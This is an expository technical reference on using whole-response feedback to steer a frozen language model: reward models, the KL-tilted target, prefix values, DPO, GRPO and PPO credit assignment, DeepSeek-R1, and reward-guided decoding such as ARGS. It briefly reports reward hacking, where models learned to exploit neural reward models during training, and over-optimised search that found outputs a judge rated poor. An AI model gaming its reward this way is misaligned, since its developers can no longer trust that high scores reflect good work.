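# Controlling a language model during generation when feedback covers only finished responses

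## How a model chooses its next token, and where feedback on finished text comes in

A large language model produces text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, or single characters. It picks one token at a time, adds it to the text, and stops when it picks a special token that marks the end of the response. People who judge the output mostly judge the finished response. They pick the better of two answers, run a program against its tests, or compare the last line of a solution with an answer key. Such a judgement, whether a preference, a score, or a pass/fail verdict, is whole-response feedback, also called sequence-level or outcome feedback.

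Developers use most of this feedback for training. But someone who has a model with fixed weights and a program that scores finished responses may want to use the scores to get better responses from the model. This is hard because the model has to choose its fifth token, for example, long before there is a finished response to score. For at least one widely used definition of "better", a little algebra shows exactly how much a score for finished text can contribute to that choice.

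### One token at a time

The prompt and the tokens generated so far make up the prefix. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) describes how a transformer, the usual type of neural network for language, processes this prefix. The network converts each token into a vector, passes the vectors through its layers, and multiplies the resulting vector by a matrix with one column for every token in the vocabulary. This gives one number for each possible next token. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The system then either samples a token according to those probabilities or takes the most likely one, as *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) describes. It adds the chosen token to the prefix and repeats the computation.

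Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for a response with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the base model, the frozen model whose output someone wants to control. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

Nothing in this loop measures how the response will turn out. At each step, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens given the text so far, and plain generation never goes back to revise a token. If the model tends to produce good responses, that is because training has already shifted these probabilities.

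### From comparisons to a reward model

The most common raw material is the preference pair: one prompt, two responses, and a mark for the one that the annotator prefers. To turn a pile of such pairs into a score, developers train a reward model. The standard recipe, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full, rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons. That model gives every item a hidden strength and takes the chance that one item beats another to be its share of the two strengths combined. With strengths written as $e^{r}$, the chance that response $y_1$ beats $y_2$ becomes

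$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Equal rewards mean an even chance. A lead of 1 means that the annotator prefers the leader about 73% of the time, and a lead of 3 about 95%.

Training minimises $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$ over the pairs. The loss is 0.13 for a pair that the reward model ranks correctly by a margin of 2, and 2.13 for a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin, so wrongly ranked pairs influence the updates most. The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that takes the network's internal vector at the last token of the response and outputs a single number.

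In this recipe, only the differences between rewards for the same prompt matter, so adding a constant to all of them changes nothing, and a reward of 4 means little on its own. Annotators sometimes record how strongly they prefer a response, but Lambert reports that the usual practice is to keep only which response was chosen and which was rejected. Meta's Llama 2 team added a term for the strength of preference, but Meta dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. Where an automatic check exists, such as a unit test, developers can skip the reward model and use the check's result, 1 or 0, as the score.

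In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model generates responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the weights so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The objective also penalises divergence from the base model. The penalty is a coefficient β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another.

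Direct preference optimisation (DPO) optimises the same objective without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It trains the model directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with each probability measured against the base model's.

### Three properties that people run together

The common complaint that preference feedback "comes too late" to control generation mixes up three properties that need different remedies.

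Whole-response feedback gives one score for many tokens. If two solutions to an arithmetic problem differ only in one wrong digit, the wrong solution gets the lower score, but the score doesn't show which digit is wrong. Lambert describes RLHF as treating the entire completion as one action with one reward, which reinforcement learning researchers call a bandit problem. DPO has a similar limitation. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that a single mistake in a long chain of reasoning leads DPO to penalise the whole output.

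Post-hoc feedback arrives after the last token, but it can be far more detailed than one number per response. An annotator can mark each step of a finished solution as correct, neutral or incorrect, which is how developers get data for process reward models (models that score steps of reasoning). The model can't use those marks to write that solution, because they arrive after it is complete.

Feedback is training-only when no signal arrives while the model is in use. The term describes how people deploy a score, not the score itself. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of methods that learn from rewards, classifies rewards along separate dimensions, including whether they judge outcomes or intermediate steps and whether they act during training, during inference (while the model generates) or after inference. This separation is useful because a reward that judges only finished responses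 can still be applied while the model is in use. Best-of-N, for example, samples N finished responses and returns the one with the highest reward.

Of the three properties, the restriction to training is the easy one to remove when the model is frozen, since anyone with the reward model can run it at any time. Running it more often does not remove the other two, because its score still does not show which token was at fault, and there is no finished response to score until generation ends. Steering the fifth token requires a judgement about the first five, which whole-response feedback does not directly supply.

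Training on whole-response feedback can still change the probabilities of individual tokens. Xiao and colleagues observe that standard RLHF optimises at the token level, although the reward arrives only after the full response. They note that a second model, the value model, distributes credit for that reward among the tokens. What the trained model retains of this feedback is a separate question.

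### The tilted target

To see what the score implies for a single token, one first has to fix what the ideal output would be. Simply asking for the highest reward is risky, because a reward model is a proxy, and the response that maximises it may be odd text on which the proxy fails. The RLHF objective is the usual compromise. For a given prompt it asks for the distribution π over responses that maximises

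$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

This problem has a solution in closed form, and Lambert's derivation of it is short. The KL divergence is itself an average over responses drawn from π, namely the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so both terms fit under one average. Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of

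$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Now define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Using it, we can write the expression to minimise as $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical. So the optimum is the tilted target $\pi^*$, which gives each response its probability under the base model multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divided by $Z(x)$.

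The temperature β sets how strongly the reward shifts the base model's probabilities. With β = 1, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds relative to any other response by about 2.7. With β = 0.5 the factor is about 7.4, and with β = 0.1 it is about 22,000. As β grows, the target distribution approaches the base model. As β shrinks towards zero, the target concentrates on the highest-scoring responses that the base model can produce. (Some papers write $e^{\beta r}$, in which case a larger β strengthens the effect of the reward.) Adding a constant to all rewards doesn't change the target, so it doesn't matter that Bradley-Terry training leaves that constant undetermined. Doubling all rewards has the same effect as halving β.

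The derivation does not refer to the model's weights, so training is only one way to approach the tilted target. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which is to leave the base model unchanged and sample from $\pi^*$ during generation. The paper also allows multipliers other than $e^{r/\beta}$. If the multiplier is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the target is the base model restricted to responses that pass. For a model that passes a test on 2% of its attempts, the target contains only those attempts, in their original relative proportions. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) expresses a range of tasks in this form. The multiplier may come from a preference model or an answer checker, and for red-teaming (deliberately searching for a model's failures)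 it can favour bad behaviour.

### What the target implies for the next token

The tilted target is a distribution over whole responses, and generation needs one over next tokens. Getting from one to the other takes a sum. The target's probability for a response that begins with the tokens $y_{1:t}$ is the total over all ways to finish it. Each term in that total contains the factor $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:t} \mid x)$, which comes out in front, and what remains is an average:

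$$\pi^*(y_{1:t} \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:t} \mid x)\, V(x, y_{1:t}), \qquad V(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta} \mid x, y_{1:t}\right].$$

$V$ is the prefix value: let the base model continue from the prefix in every possible way, and average $e^{r/\beta}$ over the results, weighted by how likely each continuation is. Dividing this formula by the same formula for the prefix one token shorter gives the rule for the next token:

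$$\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\, \frac{V(x, y_{1:t})}{V(x, y_{<t})}.$$

The rule multiplies the base model's probability for each candidate token by the value of the prefix that token would create. The denominator is the same for every candidate and only rescales the results so that they add up to one. Rohatgi and colleagues give this rule, and Zhao and colleagues reach the same rule but call the prefix values optimal "twist functions".

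In an example small enough to work out by hand, there are two tokens, a and b, and each response is two tokens long. The base model assigns equal probability to all four responses. The value of $e^{r/\beta}$ is 9 for ab and 1 for the others, so at β = 1 the reward is about 2.2 for ab and 0 for the others.

| Response | Base probability | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1/4 | 1 | 1/12 |
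| ab | 1/4 | 9 | 3/4 |
| ba | 1/4 | 1 | 1/12 |
| bb | 1/4 | 1 | 1/12 |

The last column follows from the definition. $Z$ is (1 + 9 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3, so the entry for ab is (1/4 × 9)/3 = 3/4.

The token-by-token calculation starts with the prefix values of a and b. After a, the base model continues with a or b equally often, so the prefix value of a is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. The prefix value of b is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. The base model gives each first token probability 1/2, so multiplying by the prefix values gives 2.5 for a and 0.5 for b. After rescaling, the first token is a with probability 5/6. After a first token of a, the candidates aa and ab are finished responses with values 1 and 9, so the second token is b with probability 9/10. The probability of ab is therefore 5/6 × 9/10 = 3/4, as it should be.

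The probability of starting with a rises from 1/2 to 5/6, although no one scored a by itself and half of the responses that start with a score no higher than those that start with b. It rises only because a can lead to ab, which scores higher. A system that left the first token to the base model and used the score only to choose the second token would produce ab with probability 1/2 × 9/10 = 45%. Even though it would make the second choice perfectly, it would fall well short of 75% because half of its responses would already have started with b.

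The prefix value averages $e^{r/\beta}$ over continuations, so it can rank prefixes differently from the average reward. Suppose one prefix always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal chance. Both have an average reward of 1, but at β = 1 the first has a prefix value of 2.7 and the second 4.2, so the tilted target favours the second. At β = 0.1, it does so by a factor of about 11,000. The soft value, which is β times the logarithm of the prefix value, is on the same scale as the reward. It moves from the average reward over continuations, when β is very large, to the best attainable reward as β approaches zero. The "value function" of ordinary reinforcement learning is a different quantity, usually an expected reward.

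### Why nobody computes it exactly

Given the base model and β, whole-response feedback therefore determines the probability of every next token. But calculating that probability exactly requires an average over all possible continuations, and real text has far too many to sum in practice. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 100 tokens still to come, the sum for one prefix has about $10^{470}$ terms, and each candidate for the next token requires a separate sum.

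*Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) contrasts next-token models, which normalise their probabilities over one vocabulary at each step, with models that score whole sequences, whose scores define a distribution only after a single normalisation over all sequences. Zhao and colleagues call a whole-sequence target "non-causal" because its probabilities for early tokens depend on scores for text that does not exist yet. DPO avoids computing the normalising constant $Z(x)$ by comparing two finished responses to the same prompt, which makes the constant cancel. $Z(x)$ also cancels between two candidate next tokens, but their prefix values do not, and computing those values takes the most computation.

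The natural substitute is to sample some rollouts (continuations generated to the end), score them, and average the results. The estimate is right on average but can be badly wrong in any one case. Suppose that one continuation in a thousand has an $e^{r/\beta}$ of about 22,000 while all others have 1. The true prefix value is then about 23. Nine times out of ten, a sample of a hundred rollouts won't include the rare continuation, and the estimate will be 1. When the sample does include it, the estimate jumps to 220 or more.

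For some scores, the prefix value is easy to compute exactly. Rohatgi and colleagues use an example with three equally likely tokens a, b and c, and a verdict that passes any response without a c. If the prefix contains no c, each remaining token avoids c with probability 2/3, so with $k$ tokens to go the prefix value is $(2/3)^k$. After a c, it is zero. The rule for the next token is then to never pick c and otherwise follow the base model, which requires no summing. A reward model trained on human preferences has no such simple structure. Rohatgi and colleagues consider it typically intractable to compute the prefix value exactly in such cases, so practical methods use an estimate, often a learned one.

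### Where control can act during use

A frozen model offers four places to intervene: the prompt, the network's internal vectors, the next-token probabilities and the choice among outputs. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) groups instructions and worked examples together as input-level interventions, and contrasts them with activation steering, which edits the internal vectors while the network runs. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (2026) argues that natural language often cannot specify a behaviour precisely, and that activation steering is hard for practitioners to adopt and does not always generalise. Other methods change the next-token probabilities after the network has computed them, for instance by reweighting them with an auxiliary model. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) describes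 this line of work as parallel to activation steering. Best-of-N acts on the choice among outputs. The rest of this reference concerns the last two places. A score for finished responses can rank outputs directly, and the prefix value is exactly the factor by which that score would change a token's probability.

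## Working out what training on whole-response feedback leaves in the model

A frozen base model has no built-in prefix values for someone else's score, but a developer could have trained it on that score beforehand. A common objection to such training is mostly false if the model is perfectly trained. The objection is that the training cannot give fine-grained control, because the feedback judges whole responses and stops when training stops.

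### A perfectly trained model contains the prefix values

If training reached the optimum of the RLHF objective, the tilted target, the model's next-token probabilities would already contain the prefix values, and nobody would have to compute them while the model runs. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work this out token by token. They treat the prefix as a state and the next token as an action that extends it. Write $S$ for the soft value (β times the logarithm of the prefix value). When the only reward comes at the end, their result amounts to

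$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} = S(x, y_{1:t}) - S(x, y_{<t}).$$

The left side compares the two models' probabilities for one token, and the right side is the change in soft value that the token brings. In the two-token example above, where ab was the high-scoring response, perfect training raises the probability of a first token a from 1/2 to 5/6, a factor of 5/3, matching the rise in prefix value from 3 to 5. The probability of b after a rises from 1/2 to 9/10, a factor of 9/5, matching the rise in prefix value from 5 to 9. Although nobody scored the tokens individually, the trained probabilities divide the credit for ab almost evenly between them.

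DPO sees only comparisons between whole responses, but its loss depends on the sum of these log-ratios over the tokens. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any reward consistent with the Bradley-Terry model, though how close DPO gets to the right reward still depends on the training data. They also show that every language model is optimal for some token-level reward. Even a badly trained model must therefore be optimal for some reward, but not the one the developer intended.

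Rafailov and colleagues ran a small check of whether DPO learns this division of credit among tokens in practice. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. In their main example, they took a correct summary of a post about a job interview and changed the offered salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management position. The token-level log-ratios identified the two errors and changed little elsewhere. They call the evidence qualitative and ask for a larger study.

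A second experiment on the same task suggests where real training falls short. A perfectly trained model is the tilted target, so its most probable response is the one with the best trade-off between reward and probability under the base model. Rafailov and colleagues searched their trained model for its most probable responses to 256 test prompts, with five candidates at a time. This raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the dataset's preferred one by 10–15%. A perfectly trained model could show the same gain, so the gain is not evidence of poor training. But with more candidates, the win rate fell and the summaries became far longer, which they interpreted as a sign of over-optimisation. The wider search apparently found summaries that were probable under the trained model but that GPT-4 judged poor.

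### How much data it takes to learn about steps

A perfect model exists, but training one might take an unrealistic number of scores. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) address this question in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, which compares outcome supervision, where each response gets one total, with process supervision, where every step gets a reward. In their setting, a response has $H$ steps, each with a hidden reward, and the learner sees only the sum. The learner fits a step-level reward function $\hat r$ by least squares, matching its total for each response to the observed sum. It then uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards and passes the completed data to any algorithm that requires them.

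Their main theorem bounds the error of this substitute. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true average reward of a policy π, $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its average reward according to $\hat r$, and $n$ the number of scored responses, all collected with a policy $\pi_{\text{off}}$. If the true reward function belongs to the set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, for every policy π and up to a constant factor,

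$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}(\pi, \pi_{\text{off}})\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

The condition is on the step-level coverage $C_{\text{sa}}$, the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, of how often π takes an action in a state to how often $\pi_{\text{off}}$ does. When this ratio is moderate, outcome supervision needs more data than process supervision by at most a factor polynomial in $H$. Earlier analyses relied on response-level coverage, the same ratio taken over complete responses, which can be exponentially larger.

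The proof that totals can determine steps relies on many responses passing through the same state. In a single response, a large overestimate early on could cancel a large underestimate later. But if the error before a shared state varied a lot from one response to the next, the errors after that state could not cancel it every time, and the mismatch would appear in the totals.

This argument applies poorly to language models, because their state is the whole prefix. Suppose a response consists of twenty choices between left and right, the data come from a policy that chooses at random, and the target policy always goes left. If the state at each step does not depend on earlier choices, the step-level coverage is 2, while the response-level coverage is $2^{20}$, about a million. If the state is the full history, the step-level coverage is also about a million, because only one history consists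 of nineteen lefts. Jia and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of DPO that, at the level of tokens, their condition essentially reduces to coverage of whole responses. The same large ratio applies to process supervision, so their comparison between the two kinds of feedback still holds, but the bound no longer guarantees that either needs few examples. Neural networks treat similar prefixes alike, which is presumably why they learn from far fewer examples than the bound would require.

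*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by an overlapping group, limits this result for learners that collect their own data as they go. It gives an algorithm that learns from outcomes alone, using a number of samples polynomial in the horizon, provided that a single distribution can cover what all the candidate policies do. It also constructs a two-step problem whose reward depends on $d$ parameters, in which outcome feedback requires a number of samples exponential in $d$. With a reward after each step, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ rounds are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The problem was designed as a worst case, and real tasks may look nothing like it, but it disproves the general claim that step feedback never matters much.

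Some knowledge about steps cannot be learned from any number of outcomes. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) states formally that, under outcome supervision, the only evidence of whether a step was valid is a difference in the distribution of outcomes. A wrong step that a later mistake always cancels leaves no such difference. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training on outcomes can still teach a model to track whether steps are valid, if the model predicts outcomes accurately and the outcome depends closely on the steps. The paper also names cases where this argument fails, such as when a shortcut predicts the outcome without checking the reasoning.

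### What outcome rewards did for a reasoning model

*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) provides the best-known practical evidence. The company trained DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model, by reinforcement learning without first training it on worked solutions written by people. At each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. Rule-based programs rewarded correct final results, which meant matching a reference answer in mathematics and passing test cases in coding. A second reward of equal weight covered the format, and neither reward scored individual reasoning steps. Training produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero after 10,400 steps, or roughly five million responses.

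On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, accuracy for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The responses also grew longer, and the model began to go back over its own work, with its use of the word "wait" increasing suddenly at one point in training. These changes occur in the middle of a response, so feedback on finished responses did affect choices made long before the end.

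Conditions were favourable, though, because the base model already solved about one exam problem in six, so training had correct responses to reinforce. The checks were also hard to exploit. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen models learn to exploit them in large-scale training. When it later built DeepSeek-R1, which also had to please users in conversation, it used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, since longer use could lead to reward hacking. The result is therefore stronger evidence about training on pass/fail checks than on human preferences.

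### How one score reaches single tokens

During training, an algorithm has to turn one reward into an adjustment for each token. It uses the advantage, an estimate of how much better a token was than what the model would typically have written at that point. The algorithm makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less probable.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the traditional algorithm for RLHF, gets its advantages from the value model, also called the critic. This network, often about as large as the model in training, predicts the final reward from a prefix. Developers fit its predictions at every position to the reward the response eventually received. In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) describe the reward as zero until the last token, so a token's advantage is the critic's prediction after the token minus its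 prediction before it. At the last token, the actual reward replaces the later prediction. These predictions are expected rewards under the current model, not prefix values.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero, has no critic. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, and the advantage of response $i$ is its reward relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

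Every token in the response gets the same advantage $A_i$, so GRPO ranks responses against each other but does not distinguish between the tokens within a response. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states this as a theorem.

Suppose a model sets up a word problem correctly half the time, and after a correct set-up gets the arithmetic right half the time. A wrong set-up always leads to a wrong answer. The chance of a correct answer is 1/4 at the start, 1/2 after a correct set-up and 0 after a wrong one. The table shows four sampled responses that happen to match these odds. Its "exact critic" predicts these chances perfectly.

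| Response | Reward | GRPO, every token | Exact critic, set-up | Exact critic, arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct set-up, correct arithmetic | 1 | +1.73 | +0.25 | +0.50 |
| Correct set-up, arithmetic slip | 0 | −0.58 | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| Wrong set-up | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong set-up | 0 | −0.58 | −0.25 | 0 |

GRPO's numbers are larger because it divides by the standard deviation, which is 0.43 here. In the response with the slip, GRPO lowers the probability of the correct set-up as strongly as that of the slip. An exact critic would have raised the probability of the set-up and lowered only that of the arithmetic slip.

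Over the whole group, the correct set-up gets +1.73 from the successful response and −0.58 from a failed one, while the wrong set-up gets −0.58 twice, so the update still favours the correct set-up. Across many samples, a useful step appears more often in successful responses than in failed ones, which is how GRPO can work despite crude credit assignment. Within a single group, the blame on a correct set-up does not average out if the set-up appears only once and is followed by a slip, while another response reaches the right answer by a lucky guess. When all responses in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time fails all 16 attempts in 72% of groups.

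PPO would do better with an accurate critic, but predicting the final reward from half a response is hard. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, it is even harder for long reasoning, where the model may later revise or contradict what it wrote at the start. When Kazemnejad and colleagues tested critics on mathematical problems, the critics barely beat chance at ranking alternative next steps. The researchers replaced the critic's prediction with the average reward of several rollouts from the same partial solution. With this change alone, their method outperformed PPO and GRPO on two sets of mathematics problems and reached the other methods' best accuracy in as little as a third of the computing time. So the outcomes contained usable information about individual steps that the standard critic had failed to extract.

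The comparison of PPO and GRPO in *DeepSeek-R1* is consistent with this. In PPO, the setting λ determines how much weight the final reward keeps as it passes back through the tokens. At the common value of 0.95, the reward's direct weight 200 tokens before the end is $0.95^{200}$, about 0.00004, so the training signal for early tokens comes almost entirely from the critic. At λ = 1, the reward reaches them in full. On a set of competition mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when λ was 0.95 but came close to it when λ was 1.

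Much recent work tries to assign credit more finely in GRPO. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) catalogues variants that assign advantages to segments or tokens, and *DRACO* (2026) gives each step of a long task its own advantage. Dividing credit more finely does not help by itself. *ProCredit* (2026) trained multi-turn agents and either credited a measure of progress to each whole turn or divided it evenly among the turn's tokens. Agents trained with per-turn credit completed more tasks, by 8.3 percentage points at 4 billion parameters and 3.6 at 9 billion, while at 35 billion the two methods performed equally well. At the smallest size, per-token credit did worse than plain GRPO. Dividing the reward evenly among tokens added no information about which ones had mattered.

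### The limits that survive

Even a perfectly trained model reflects only the score and the strength, β, that its developers chose. Its optimality for that score doesn't help someone who has the frozen model but wants to optimize a different score. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, was trained for correct answers and scored 46.6% on a test of following instructions. DeepSeek-R1 reached 83.3% on the same test, but only after further training with additional data and rewards.

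The strength of a score is somewhat easier to change after training. Rafailov and colleagues connect their result to methods that multiply the base model's token probabilities by a power of the ratio between a trained model and its reference. In the two-token example, squaring the ratio for the model trained at β = 1 approximates the model for β = 0.5. The adjusted model produces ab 95.0% of the time, compared with 96.4% for the true target, because the square of an average is not the average of the squares. Even this approximation requires intervening while the model generates.

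A trained model also gets no new feedback on the text it is writing. If the score depends only on the prompt and the response, a perfectly trained model can sample from its target without that feedback. But whether a program passes its tests may depend on which version of a library the user has installed, and the prompt may not mention it. Training can then at best fit an average over the possible versions. Running the tests on the user's machine supplies information that the weights cannot contain.

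Even when the score is predictable, the tilted target includes poor responses by design. At β = 1, the perfect model in the example writes something other than ab one time in four, and plain generation has no step to catch this. Someone with access to the score could discard the response and sample again, which in effect applies a stronger tilt than training did.

Neither training nor guided decoding penalizes faulty steps that don't affect the outcome. If a solution that reaches the right answer through an invalid argument gets full marks, the tilted target includes such solutions, and the prefix value doesn't steer generation away from them. Avoiding them requires a different score, such as one that checks the argument itself.

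The remaining limits are practical, and better training can reduce them. Optimisation stops before the optimum, errors in the critic misdirect it, and developers often change the objective during training. When training DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so the final model had no fixed tie to the original base model and is not the tilted target for any β that the team set. Before DPO, developers commonly fine-tune the reference model on the preferred responses. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO must then, on average, make those responses less probable. The lost probability goes to responses outside the data, which could cause over-fitting.

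Unfamiliar prompts add to these errors, because nothing in training measured how the model would do on them. Even a change of format can matter. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that adding a few worked examples to the prompt consistently made the model perform worse. Training feedback can't correct such mistakes once the weights are fixed, but a score applied while the model is in use can, if the score is reliable on that prompt.

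## Testing whether a score for finished responses can judge unfinished ones

The simplest way to use a reward model during generation is to have it score the unfinished response. The model returns a number for any text, but its score for an unfinished response may be meaningless because it was trained only on finished ones.

### Feeding prefixes to an ordinary reward model

Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, built a decoding method on this idea. At each step, ARGS takes the $k$ tokens that the base model considers most likely, appends each one to the prefix and runs the reward model on the result. A candidate token $v$ gets the score

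$$\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid x, y_{<t}) + w \cdot r(x, y_{<t}, v),$$

where the weight $w$ sets the influence of the reward. The system then takes the token with the highest score or samples from a softmax over the scores. With sampling, this matches the rule for the tilted target if $w$ equals $1/\beta$ and the reward model's output for a prefix equals the soft value, give or take a constant shared by all candidates. ARGS assumes the second condition without training for it.

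Khanov and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. They trained a reward model on the same dataset's preference pairs, and it picked the preferred response in 74.58% of validation pairs. With $k = 10$, $w = 1.5$ and at most 128 new tokens, ARGS raised the average reward by 19.56% over greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. But the same reward model guided the generation and scored the results, so this gain doesn't show that the text improved. GPT-4 compared responses to 300 prompts and rated ARGS at least as good as greedy decoding on 64.33% of them. It rated ARGS at least as good as ordinary top-k sampling on 54.33%, but that includes ties, so ARGS may have had no advantage over top-k sampling.

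On a second dataset, with the smaller OPT-1.3B model, ARGS reached an average reward of 5.98, compared with 5.88 for PPO and 5.65 for DPO. Its main attraction was that it needed no further training of the language model. Increasing $w$ raised the average reward up to a point, then lowered it. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight favours short-term rewards, because the tokens that raise the prefix score most do not always lead to good finished responses.

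Researchers still use ARGS as a baseline. For example, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) runs it with 25 candidates per step and a weight of 0.5 or 1, depending on the benchmark.

### Why the training leaves prefix scores undetermined

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) object in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained on finished responses can minimise the Bradley-Terry loss and still assign any value to unfinished ones (Theorem 1).

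The proof writes a response's score as a sum of contributions from its tokens, so a prefix's score is the sum up to that point. Training constrains only the complete sum. Suppose the two-token response ab has a reward of 2.2. The prefix a could score 0, with b contributing 2.2, or a could score 50, with b contributing −47.8. The loss is the same in both cases. There are more unknown contributions than equations to determine them, and adding preference pairs of finished responses would not change that.

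This is compatible with Jia and colleagues' result that a learner can recover useful step rewards from totals. Their guarantee concerns a policy's average total reward, which stays the same if reward moves from one token of a response to the next. ARGS uses the partial sum alone, which changes when reward moves this way. DPO avoids the problem because its token scores come from probabilities, which must add up to one at every step.

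Rashid and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a reward model that gives zero to every prefix and the correct reward to the finished response. At every position except the last, ARGS-style sampling with this model adds zero to every candidate, so its token probabilities equal the base model's. This is the system in the two-token example that sampled the first token with the base model's probabilities and produced ab only 45% of the time.

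Zero is a fairly harmless value. If the reward model scored the prefix b three points above the prefix a, sampling with $w = 1$ would start with a 5% of the time and produce ab 4% of the time, compared with 25% for ab from the unguided base model. A reward model can therefore rank finished responses perfectly and still make generation worse when it scores prefixes.

### Training on prefixes that inherit the label

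The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose is to train the reward model on prefixes as well. They cut both responses in a preference pair after $i$ tokens and assume that the prefix of the preferred response is also preferred. The loss for length $i$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_i = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^{w}_{1:i}) - r(x, y^{l}_{1:i})\big)\right],$$

where $y^w$ is the preferred response and $y^l$ the rejected one. To save computation, they train on a random sample of prefixes. During generation, their method, PARGS, uses the same scoring formula as ARGS but normally samples the next token.

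The inherited label can be wrong for a particular pair, a weakness that later work criticises. If two responses differ in quality only because of an error at token 50, their first 20 tokens get a label that they did nothing to earn. But over many pairs, prefixes that tend to lead to preferred responses should get higher scores. Lemma 2 makes this precise: with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible reward model,

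$$\sigma\big(r(x, y^{1}_{1:i}) - r(x, y^{2}_{1:j})\big) = P_{\text{data}}\big(y^1 \succ y^2 \mid x,\, y^{1}_{1:i},\, y^{2}_{1:j}\big).$$

The difference between two prefix scores then gives the probability that a response beginning with the first prefix beats one beginning with the second. The continuations come from the preference dataset, which may contain responses from quite different models, rather than from the base model to be controlled.

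The lemma also needs an assumption that flexibility alone does not guarantee. Suppose prefix A always leads to a reward of 0, B always leads to 1, and C leads to 10 or −10 with equal chance. B beats A 73% of the time, but C has an even chance against both. One score per prefix cannot represent all three probabilities, because even odds require equal scores and C would have to match both A and B, which need different scores.

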